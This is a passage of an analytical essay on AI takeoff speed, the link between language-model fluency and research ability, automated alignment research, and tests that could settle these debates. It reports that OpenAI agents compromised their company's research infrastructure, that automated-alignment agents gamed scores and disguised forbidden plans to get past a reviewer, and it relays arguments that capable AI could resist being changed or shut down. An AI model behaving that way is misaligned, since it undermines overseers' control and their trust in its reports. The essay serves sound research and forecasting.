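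Mitchell is sympathetic to the idea that AI is a "normal technology" that changes society gradually, like the printing press or the library. Ruthenis also expects language models to remain useful tools into the 2030s, but he guesses that somebody will find a different approach in 5 to 15 years, and writes, "By default, everyone will die in <1 year after that."

*4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* argues that a later system could be worse because an approach that learned more efficiently might produce superhuman intelligence with far less data and computing power than language models need. The essay refers to Byrnes for a fuller argument. Researchers would also have developed many of their safety methods on language models, and those methods might not work on a system with a different design. Lunt expects language models to stop improving much, but he thinks safety work is just as necessary. He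 compares the delay to learning that a gunman will shoot you in 15 minutes instead of five.

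## What follows for the speed of AI takeoff?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Governments and researchers can learn from weaker systems before they face stronger ones if takeoff lasts ten years, but not if it lasts a few weeks.

Language models matter here because they are the most general AI systems so far. If their fluency is an early form of the ability to do research, we can watch that ability grow and estimate when it will pass ours. Otherwise, we can learn little about that date from years of better prose, and research ability could still arrive suddenly from a different kind of system. Only some of the main arguments about takeoff depend on a link between fluency and research ability.

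### Christiano's case for continuity

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects AI to improve in many steps rather than one leap. A valuable ability attracts investment, and the people it funds look for every improvement. A sudden leap would require a huge improvement that they had all missed. So before any AI can do AI research as well as people, there should be one that does it a bit worse, and companies will already be using it.

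The historical evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that looked for sudden jumps in measures such as ship size and bridge length. In the conversation between Christiano and colleagues, Carl Shulman said that such jumps are rare when many people are working on a technology, including in computer science. He said a sudden leap to general AI just as AI began to speed up its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle". Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that an algorithm for scientific reasoning that needs little compute either exists or doesn't, regardless of the record of other technologies. He is right that specific knowledge about AI should outweigh that record. But nobody in the conversation had much of that knowledge, and without it the record is a reasonable place to start.

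Christiano also argued that there would be no jump when AI took over its own development from people. If AI could improve itself much faster than people could improve it, it would have taken over earlier. The two speeds should therefore be similar at the changeover.

Smooth progress can still be very fast. Christiano guessed that efficiency doubles about once a year when people do the research, and would double in about six months once AI did most of it. He expected later doublings to take even less time. If each took half as long as the one before, they would take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into a year. Progress would speed up without a sudden jump, though physical limits would eventually stop this pattern.

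The argument about investment doesn't depend on language models. But Ajeya Cotra, explaining Christiano's view, added that the kind of AI that will transform the world had already had its "Kitty Hawk moment", a reference to the Wright brothers' first flight. This claim depends on the link between fluency and general reasoning, because it treats GPT-3 and its successors as early versions of that AI. If they aren't, Christiano could still be right that poor versions will come first, but we would not have seen them yet, and the trends we have measured would belong to a different technology. The results of 2026 make the link much more plausible than it was in 2021, at least for mathematics and programming.

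### Gaps and thresholds

Ngo's point that people will do whatever AI can't is another reason to expect a smooth takeoff. If people already do the step a model can't, the model changes less by learning that step than it would if it worked alone. In their conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky also applied this to human history. Ngo thought culture had made such a sharp difference to our ancestors because nobody else was there to do what they couldn't. He thought they would have developed more gradually if they'd had another intelligent species to learn from.

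Yudkowsky replied that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth curves, and that people imagine a smooth whole only when they don't know the details. Human history had a threshold at communication or culture. He expected the history of AI to have some strange thresholds too, though he didn't say where.

One consequence of Ngo's argument supports Yudkowsky. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a person one day. If AI does nine of them 100 times as fast and a person does the last, the project takes 1.09 days, about nine times as fast as before. If AI then does the last step 100 times as fast too, the project takes 0.1 days, which is about 11 times as fast again. People who do the steps AI can't yet do make early progress smoother, but they also become the bottleneck, so replacing them can cause a sudden speedup.

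Something like this bottleneck already exists at Anthropic, where human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Machines can take over review gradually, starting with the easiest changes, so removing this bottleneck need not cause a jump in speed. It is harder to see how a machine could gradually take over a step such as inventing a concept.

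Ngo's point about gaps holds even if fluency is no guide to research ability, since AI only has to be useful for part of the work. His village-idiot argument would be weaker in that case, because it relies on fluency.

### Would the economy give a warning?

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently, and everyone would notice growth that fast.

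Yudkowsky expected no such warning, because he thought GDP would change little until AI was powerful enough to bypass the human economy entirely. Before then, people would build businesses that relied mostly on people and used AI for one thing it did well, take the profit and stop there. He also thought regulation would hold back growth. In his view, GDP could already be twice as high if the law allowed people to build houses and hire freely. Weaker AI might raise potential GDP from double to quadruple actual GDP, but the law would still block the gains. Investors would choose easier profits in unregulated products such as artificial companions, which would not improve mining or steel production.

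A reader of the conversations pointed out that housing and healthcare make up about a third of GDP, so if their output stayed the same while everything else doubled, total output would rise by only 67%. People also tend to spend a larger share of their income on both as they get richer, which would hold measured growth down further.

So far the economy fits both views. The reported annual revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic total about $135 billion, a little over 0.1% of world output. Christiano himself thought that if takeoff was fast, AI companies might still be only about 1% of the economy when it happened. GDP is therefore a poor early warning of takeoff, and the lack of a sharp rise so far is little reason to think that takeoff is far away.

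Yudkowsky's prediction is easier to believe if fluency doesn't lead to research ability, because fluent systems could then sell well for years while the abilities that mattered developed elsewhere.

### Could a harmless system do alignment research?

Many alignment researchers hope to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This works only if AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous.

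Yudkowsky thought that if a model produced credible new science, people had probably trained it "beyond the point of safe shallowness". He asked why such a model would not also notice that it and humans exist. A system that knows people might change it or switch it off can plan to prevent that. He thought alignment research was no safer than other science in this respect, because the danger comes from how powerful the work is.

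Nate Soares thinks there are deep reasons why it would be dangerous to train an AI to do research that makes a real difference, including alignment research, according to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a summary of an exchange from late 2022.

On this view, the link between fluency and research ability matters less to safety than one might hope. Without the link, language models stay harmless but can't do the research, and with it they become useful and dangerous at about the same time.

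At the end of Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation, Soares named two points on which they disagreed:

1. **Deep generality.** The dispute over this concept was partly about whether deep generality quickly turns a harmless system into a dangerous one, and whether the systems people build will acquire it before the period of acute risk is over.
2. **Ending the period of acute risk.** This is roughly the time during which somebody could cause a catastrophe by building a powerful AI. They disagreed about how easily people could end it through politics or harmless AI alone.

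Evidence about fluency bears mostly on the first point. Someone could accept that deep generality is real and dangerous, yet believe that governments will control the necessary chips in time. Ngo was more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky, who argued that a more powerful AI, unlike a more powerful nuclear weapon, makes its owner richer, up to a dangerous threshold that nobody can see in advance. Shulman added that the biological weapons treaty failed because it had no provisions for verification, while treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons had them and worked.

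Recent events also suggest that a system can be risky without being deep. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service it used for training. These agents still needed a lot of human help with long research tasks. Yudkowsky argues that deep systems are dangerous, but his argument doesn't show that shallower ones are safe.

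### Automated researchers on ten known problems

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the best experiment on whether AI can help with alignment. The experiment used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. The behaviours included deception, helping with harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

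Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the remaining gap that the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

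Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which falls to zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve. The researchers rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

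For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

Chen and colleagues warn that this was not an equal contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also had far more chances of a lucky score, because their best method was chosen from about 150, compared with a handful of human ideas per problem. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The fairer conclusion is that the agents can find good methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent,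 by trying a great many.

Most of this work was shallow in Yudkowsky's sense. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on a published idea by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the strongest form of the worry, that no AI can do useful alignment work until it is deep enough to be dangerous.

It is much weaker evidence about the problems that worry Yudkowsky most. Each of the ten failures already had benchmarks the agents could try to improve on, but a new or rare failure would have none. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and nobody could test hundreds of methods for fixing those at 30 minutes each. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

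A monitoring system caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor may have missed some cheating.

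In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is close to what the plan requires, although Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit and the two models were nearly equal in general ability.

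Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why success on measurable problems may not carry over to alignment research, much of which involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise. They argue that even an AI that does not sabotage the research could produce work that looks compelling but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. People would then deploy a dangerous system, confident that it was safe. Fluency makes this worse because a well-written safety argument is harder to distrust.

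### How much AI research do models already do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how far AI is taking over their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure depends on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models.

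AI can lead a quarter of the work without making the whole a quarter faster or four times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that a recent model multiplied their output by about four. Both could be true. If AI made some tasks four times as fast and didn't affect the rest, research overall would be less than twice as fast as long as those tasks took less than two-thirds of the time before AI.

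The staff may also have overestimated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. METR also criticised Anthropic's report for overlooking that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of computing a day.

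These numbers measure activity better than progress. An agent may achieve much less in a day than a person does, and OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the numbers. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. We would expect roughly this division of labour if the models were better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research, but it could also reflect what researchers choose to delegate. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

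### When would the feedback sustain itself?

AI can speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the process would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The strength of the feedback is then

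strength = r × e × c

where r is the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort, e is the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more capable AI, and c is the percentage gain in capability from 1% more efficiency. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

Suppose r is 1.2, e is 1 and c is 0.5, so the strength is 0.6. A 1% improvement then leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to 0.36%, and so on. The total is 2.5%, so the feedback is useful but doesn't cause an explosion. With a strength of 1.2, each round would be larger than the one before.

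Cunningham and colleagues apply this to real systems using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that the feedback would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on a rough calculation from reported gains among engineers, the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, so the process is not yet self-sustaining, though the figure has been rising.

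Even full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Good ideas may become harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them. Automated researchers would also need computing power for their experiments, so adding more of them without adding chips would not speed up research proportionally. According to one estimate, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and nearly all the rest for experiments.

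Rapid progress can also mislead us about whether the feedback is strong enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which research can be fast without amplifying itself, and can start to amplify itself before anyone sees it accelerate. If companies share their improvements, the whole industry can reach that point even if no single company has. Anthropic's judgement that its pace has not doubled is therefore more reassuring about the present than about the next year.

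To keep the feedback going, AI has to be good at the narrow task of improving algorithms, but it doesn't have to be good at managing a hospital or inventing a new theory in biology. Improvements to algorithms are often easy to check because a better algorithm gets the same result with less computing. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI research could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the wider economy. Such a takeoff could begin even if language models never acquired a general reasoning capacity, but it would become general only if better algorithms also improved performance in fields where data are scarce and answers are hard to check.

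### From two days to a month

Many forecasts avoid such models and simply extend a trend. The time horizons that METR measures for AI systems had reached at least 16 hours by spring 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed to get there is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

Counting from spring 2026, models would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in about 14 months, by mid-2027, if the length of tasks they can complete doubles every four months, as it has recently. If it doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, reaching that point would take about 24 months, until spring 2028.

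AI could shorten the doubling time by speeding up research. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the 14 months would become about 12. The trend could also flatten. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers this unlikely because no flattening is visible yet. But growth that will later level off can look exponential until it is well under way, so the lack of visible flattening is only weak evidence that the trend will continue.

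The calculation also assumes that a month of work requires the same ability as two days of work, only more of it. That is plausible for a large software project, which a model can divide into parts and test as it goes. A month of scientific research is more likely to include one of Yudkowsky's deep steps, such as realising that the original question was wrong. If models managed that step in only one project in ten, and more training of the current kind didn't help, they would never reach a 50% horizon of one month in such research, even if their software horizon kept doubling every four months.

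## Which tests could settle the question?

An experiment might show whether research contains steps that current training can't teach. Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for such an experiment in 2021 but couldn't find one whose result they would predict differently.

A test can separate two views only if they give its result different probabilities. Suppose an onlooker thinks two people are equally likely to be right. After the result, the onlooker's odds in favour of the first person should be

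odds = P(result | first person's view) / P(result | second person's view)

If the first gave the result a probability of 60% and the second 55%, the ratio is only 1.09 to 1. Forecasters sometimes express this ratio in bits by taking its base-2 logarithm, so a ratio of 2 is one bit.

### The tests of 2021

Ngo suggested quizzing GPT-3 against people who had spent a month with an economics textbook. He asked Yudkowsky whether about 0.5%, 5% or 50% of them would beat GPT-3, but Yudkowsky typed a shrug, and they never arrived at an estimate. Yudkowsky had claimed that GPT-3 couldn't invent anything, which a quiz about inflation wouldn't test.

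Debating an economics professor and writing well-reviewed papers both failed as tests because Yudkowsky accepted in advance that a machine might do either without being able to do science.

All three tests measured the quality of text, which both men expected to improve. To distinguish between their views, a test would have had to measure something that good text doesn't guarantee, such as whether an experiment came out as the model had predicted.

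### How the forecasts turned out

Yudkowsky also said what he expected of later systems, though he gave no probabilities.

| Expectation in 2021 | Record up to December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 won't start producing reasonable science papers that are correct | Nobody has shown that it did | Right |
| GPT-5, with the same design as GPT-3 but more layers and training, "largely" won't either | GPT-5 didn't become a reliable author of correct papers, but its training also included a lot of reinforcement learning | Probably right, but loosely worded |
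| Mathematics is shallower than science | Models solved famous problems in mathematics before they did anything comparable in a laboratory | Right about the order, unproven about depth |
| There won't be a long period in which AIs converse like people and run their own companies but are poor at science | Models converse well, but none has shown that it can run a company | Too early, and "long" is too vague |
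| In five years, people won't be getting science papers out of shallow thinking by any method | An OpenAI model wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, some with computer-checked proofs | Too vague |

The first forecast was right, but its success is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If he would have given it a 99% probability and Ngo 95%, it favours Yudkowsky by a ratio of only 1.04. The third can't favour either man because they agreed on it. Ngo predicted it in advance, reasoning that mathematics is like Go, and Yudkowsky said he had the same sense. Proof checkers could also explain why mathematics came first.

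The last forecast came due almost exactly when OpenAI published its manuscripts, in October 2026. The manuscripts seem to count against the forecast, but they don't clearly refute it. Yudkowsky had called such a result an "imaginable surprise", and without a separate measure of depth he could reply that the system was no longer shallow. He may also have had a kind of science other than mathematics in mind.

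### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did put a number on one forecast. In November 2021, he and Paul Christiano discussed whether, by 2025, an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more, so both expected it not to happen. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which under his rules was usually problem 6.

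Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money. If we take Yudkowsky's probability of a gold medal as 16% and Christiano's as 8%, a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.16/0.08, or one bit. No medal would favour Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano at first thought 2025 was completely out of reach, but he raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He explained this in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page where people bet on the outcome with play money. Under the terms he set out there, the AI had to exist before the contest and work within the 4.5 hours allowed each day. It could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language but would get no partial credit, and a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best.

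In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems scored 28 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, which met the silver-medal standard, but they needed up to three days, and experts had to translate the problems into formal language. In July 2025, a version of Gemini worked directly from the official wording and solved five of the six problems within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that IMO coordinators gave it 35 points. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model, but the company hadn't entered the competition, and three former medallists graded the model's proofs. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold.

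The coordinators checked the answers but not the systems that produced them, so the public has only the companies' word that they followed the other terms. Christiano was satisfied, and a comment under his original post reports that he confirmed the result. Neither model solved problem 6, so his forecast about the hardest problem held.

### What did the medals show?

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very abrupt one, from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds and the second multiplies them by about 2.3, so he was ready to learn a fair amount from one contest.

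But he also said that the bet had little to do with his main disagreements with Yudkowsky. His argument for smooth progress applies to fields with heavy investment, and theorem proving had never attracted much, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods. The bet mostly tested his intuition about how hard olympiad problems would be for a machine. He later described his first estimates as a classic case of "overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain".

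The 2025 problems made the medals even less informative. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The models solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25 but not problem 6, which was rated 50. An olympiad usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 olympiad had only one. In May, Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30, and one of Google's specialised systems had solved one rated 40 the year before. The new models therefore had almost no chance to show a new ability, because any ability between 25 and 50 on Chen's scale would have given the same score.

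Epoch AI's essay credits the models with reliability, because each had to submit a single proof per problem and none of the five had a logical gap. The result bears on the view that models reason well only where a program can check their answers, because these proofs were in ordinary language and no program could grade them automatically. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an OpenAI researcher said that the company had gone beyond clear, checkable rewards and had not used a method specific to the task. If so, the result is evidence against that view, but outsiders can't confirm the researcher's claim. Google did prepare its model for the task, with extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems.

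The proofs are also a small piece of evidence about fluency. The logic of OpenAI's model was sound, but it wrote in a clipped shorthand, like private notes, that a judge of prose would have marked down. The judge would also have marked down both models for wordiness on the easiest problem, where they filled paragraphs with algebra to reach a conclusion that Chen's solution states in a sentence, probably because they couldn't picture the triangle.

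By 2026, several systems had perfect olympiad scores, which removes the doubt about whether models can solve hard problems. Olympiads don't test whether a model can find a question worth asking, since the organisers supply the questions.

### Models that stop in the past

A model can't have memorised a discovery made after its training text ends. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has therefore proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. According to Asia Business Daily's February 2026 news report *DeepMind CEO*, he would regard success as proof of AGI.

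Zahavy (2026) gives a reason to expect failure in *LLMs can't jump*. Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, says that language models have mastered finding patterns in data and are quickly mastering formal proof, but have no mechanism for proposing new explanations. He chose general relativity as his example because Einstein had so few observations to go on. On this view, better compression of the data would never have produced the theory. This contradicts the claim that reasoning comes from learning to predict well, so a success would be strong evidence for that claim and against Zahavy's.

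The cutoff date of the model's training text would affect how much the test proved. Einstein published his key idea, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907 and returned to it in a 1911 paper. A model trained on both papers would be finishing his work, while one whose text stopped in 1904 would have to invent special relativity as well. In either case, examiners could check the model's theory objectively against Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and a correct theory should give the missing 43 seconds of arc per century.

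*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one such model, which has 13 billion weights and was trained only on text from before 1931. Its training data contains 260 billion tokens, not far short of GPT-3's 300 billion. The cutoff is too late for a test on relativity, but it would allow one on Turing's theory of computation (1936) or nuclear fission (1938).

Success by talkie would be strong evidence, but failure would be weak evidence. The model is much smaller than GPT-3, and even GPT-3 wouldn't be expected to discover relativity. It was also trained on only about a fifteenth as much text as OLMo 2, a small modern model, because less text was available by 1930.

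Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a more direct attempt. Its developer trained a model on 22 billion tokens from before 1900, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to explain why the old physics failed to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own evaluation, and a later version does better. But at every stage the developer used hindsight that physicists in 1900 didn't have. The developer knew which observations would matter, rewarded the model for doubting the theory that later failed, and kept the version from the point in training where the evaluation score peaked.

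A test could mix false leads with real discoveries. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which turned out not to exist. If a model rebuilds physics around N-rays as readily as around the photoelectric effect, it is writing fluently about whatever it is given. A response that proposes repeating Blondlot's experiment would be closer to scientific reasoning.

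Developers could also tune a model to a particular discovery if they know the test will use it. To prevent this, *The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, proposes that they first submit the system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts would then choose a past breakthrough without telling them beforehand, and supply a dataset with all later knowledge removed. According to the article, preparing this dataset would be hard. An old book may have a modern introduction, and a scanned journal may carry the wrong date. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* reports that talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as full of steamships. These answers suggest that its training text is mostly free of later material, but a single misdated physics article could still spoil a test on physics.

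Computing is the cheap part. Training takes roughly

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

which for talkie is about 2 × 10^22. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, one training run costs around $42,000. Cleaning the text and paying experts to judge the answers would probably cost more.

Two other designs avoid retraining. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, suggests testing models on a discovery too recent for them to know, to see whether they start asking the right questions. The bacterial DNA test of Google's AI co-scientist was similar. However, models may already have seen the answer, because unpublished results circulate in talks, drafts and scientists' conversations with chatbots. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) instead has models reason within an unfamiliar framework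 of physics. They have to infer its laws, formulate them, make predictions and review the results, and Zhang commits to the plan for each test in advance. Because the laws are invented, models can't have learned them from leaked results. But the inventor had to think of the laws first, so the test can't show whether a model would think of something nobody else had.

### Fluency without the textbooks

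An experiment on the training text could distinguish what a model gains by learning to write from what it gains by reading other people's reasoning, which none of these tests does. Researchers would train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one on ordinary web text and the other on text without mathematics, program code, scientific papers, textbooks or worked arguments. They would continue training until both models predicted everyday stories and news equally well, then give both a set of unfamiliar problems.

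If a model trained only on ordinary prose did as well as one trained on text containing reasoning, predicting ordinary prose would be enough to produce reasoning, as Sutskever's detective novel example suggests. If only the model trained on reasoning could solve the problems, the ability would come from the reasoning in its text, and fluency alone would be poor evidence of it. Researchers could then give both models the same reinforcement learning. If the model trained on ordinary prose quickly caught up, the later training would be supplying most of the ability.

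A model trained without textbooks wouldn't have learned what a derivative is, so a fair comparison would need problems that require almost no knowledge, like the coloured grids of ARC-AGI. The filter is a bigger problem, because people also reason in novels, sports reports and everyday arguments. A light filter would leave much of this reasoning in, but a strict one may remove so much text that the second model never becomes properly fluent, which would itself suggest that the two abilities are hard to separate. Researchers could train models with several strengths of filter and see whether fluency and reasoning fall together. On the assumptions above, each run with 7 billion weights and 4 trillion tokens would cost about $350,000, so a large institute could afford even four or five.

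### Ideas that someone has to carry out

In Si and colleagues' study, the model's ideas lost their early lead over human ideas once people had carried them out. The study's 43 projects were too few to show whether the model's ideas ended up worse. The final gap was 0.56 points. If projects' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, researchers would need about 72 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. At 100 hours per project and $50 an hour, the 144 projects would cost $720,000 in wages.

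If a current model's ideas held up as well as the human ones, that would count against the suspicion that fluency makes a model's science look better than it is. Another large drop would confirm the suspicion. The reviewers should commit to their criteria before anyone starts work, to guard against hindsight, and the people carrying out the ideas should not be free to drop the difficult parts. Agents could do the experiments for much less money, but a poor result might then come from the agent's work rather than the idea. The test would cost much more outside computing, because a chemist needs a laboratory as well as 100 hours.

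### Forecasts on the record

People can also explain away a result once they know it. A few weeks after his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky read about EfficientZero, a program that had learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. In the transcript by Christiano and Yudkowsky, he says that this, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view, since an earlier program had used 200 million frames. But the earlier program had not been designed to save frames. Gwern estimated that the real improvement was about fourfold, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought twofold and fourfold gains. Yudkowsky later conceded the point to Christiano. If each man had written down beforehand how large a jump would count against his view, they could have avoided most of the argument.

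Recorded forecasts have mainly shown how badly people judge what will be hard for a machine. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that included a question about the olympiad. Domain experts gave an AI gold medal by 2025 a probability of 8.6%, almost the same as Christiano's. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave it 2.3%. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models later reached on three other tests. Even Alex Wei, who worked on OpenAI's olympiad model, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that in his first week at the company he thought a gold medal in 2025 was really unlikely.

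These errors all underestimated AI progress, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts that give models a low probability of success on the next benchmark. They are weaker evidence that models will do surprisingly well in chemistry or management, because the tournament's AI tests had clear answers that people could score. A forecaster who greatly underestimated models on every one of those tests could still be right that they will struggle where feedback is poor.

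A better list of tests would include a comparison of models' performance in mathematics and laboratory science. People who think reasoning spreads from mathematics to everything else would predict that the gap will narrow over the next few years, while those who attribute the success in mathematics to verifiers would predict that it will last. Each side should also record in advance whether it would call a success deep.

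Such forecasts require almost nothing except time, but it takes many of them to settle the question. Suppose one side gives each event a 70% chance, the other gives it 50%, and 70% is correct. Each result then provides 0.12 bits of evidence on average, so it would take about 56 independent results to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the first side. Real results are not independent, because a single better model can decide a dozen of them at once. The list would therefore have to be longer and cover several years and many fields.
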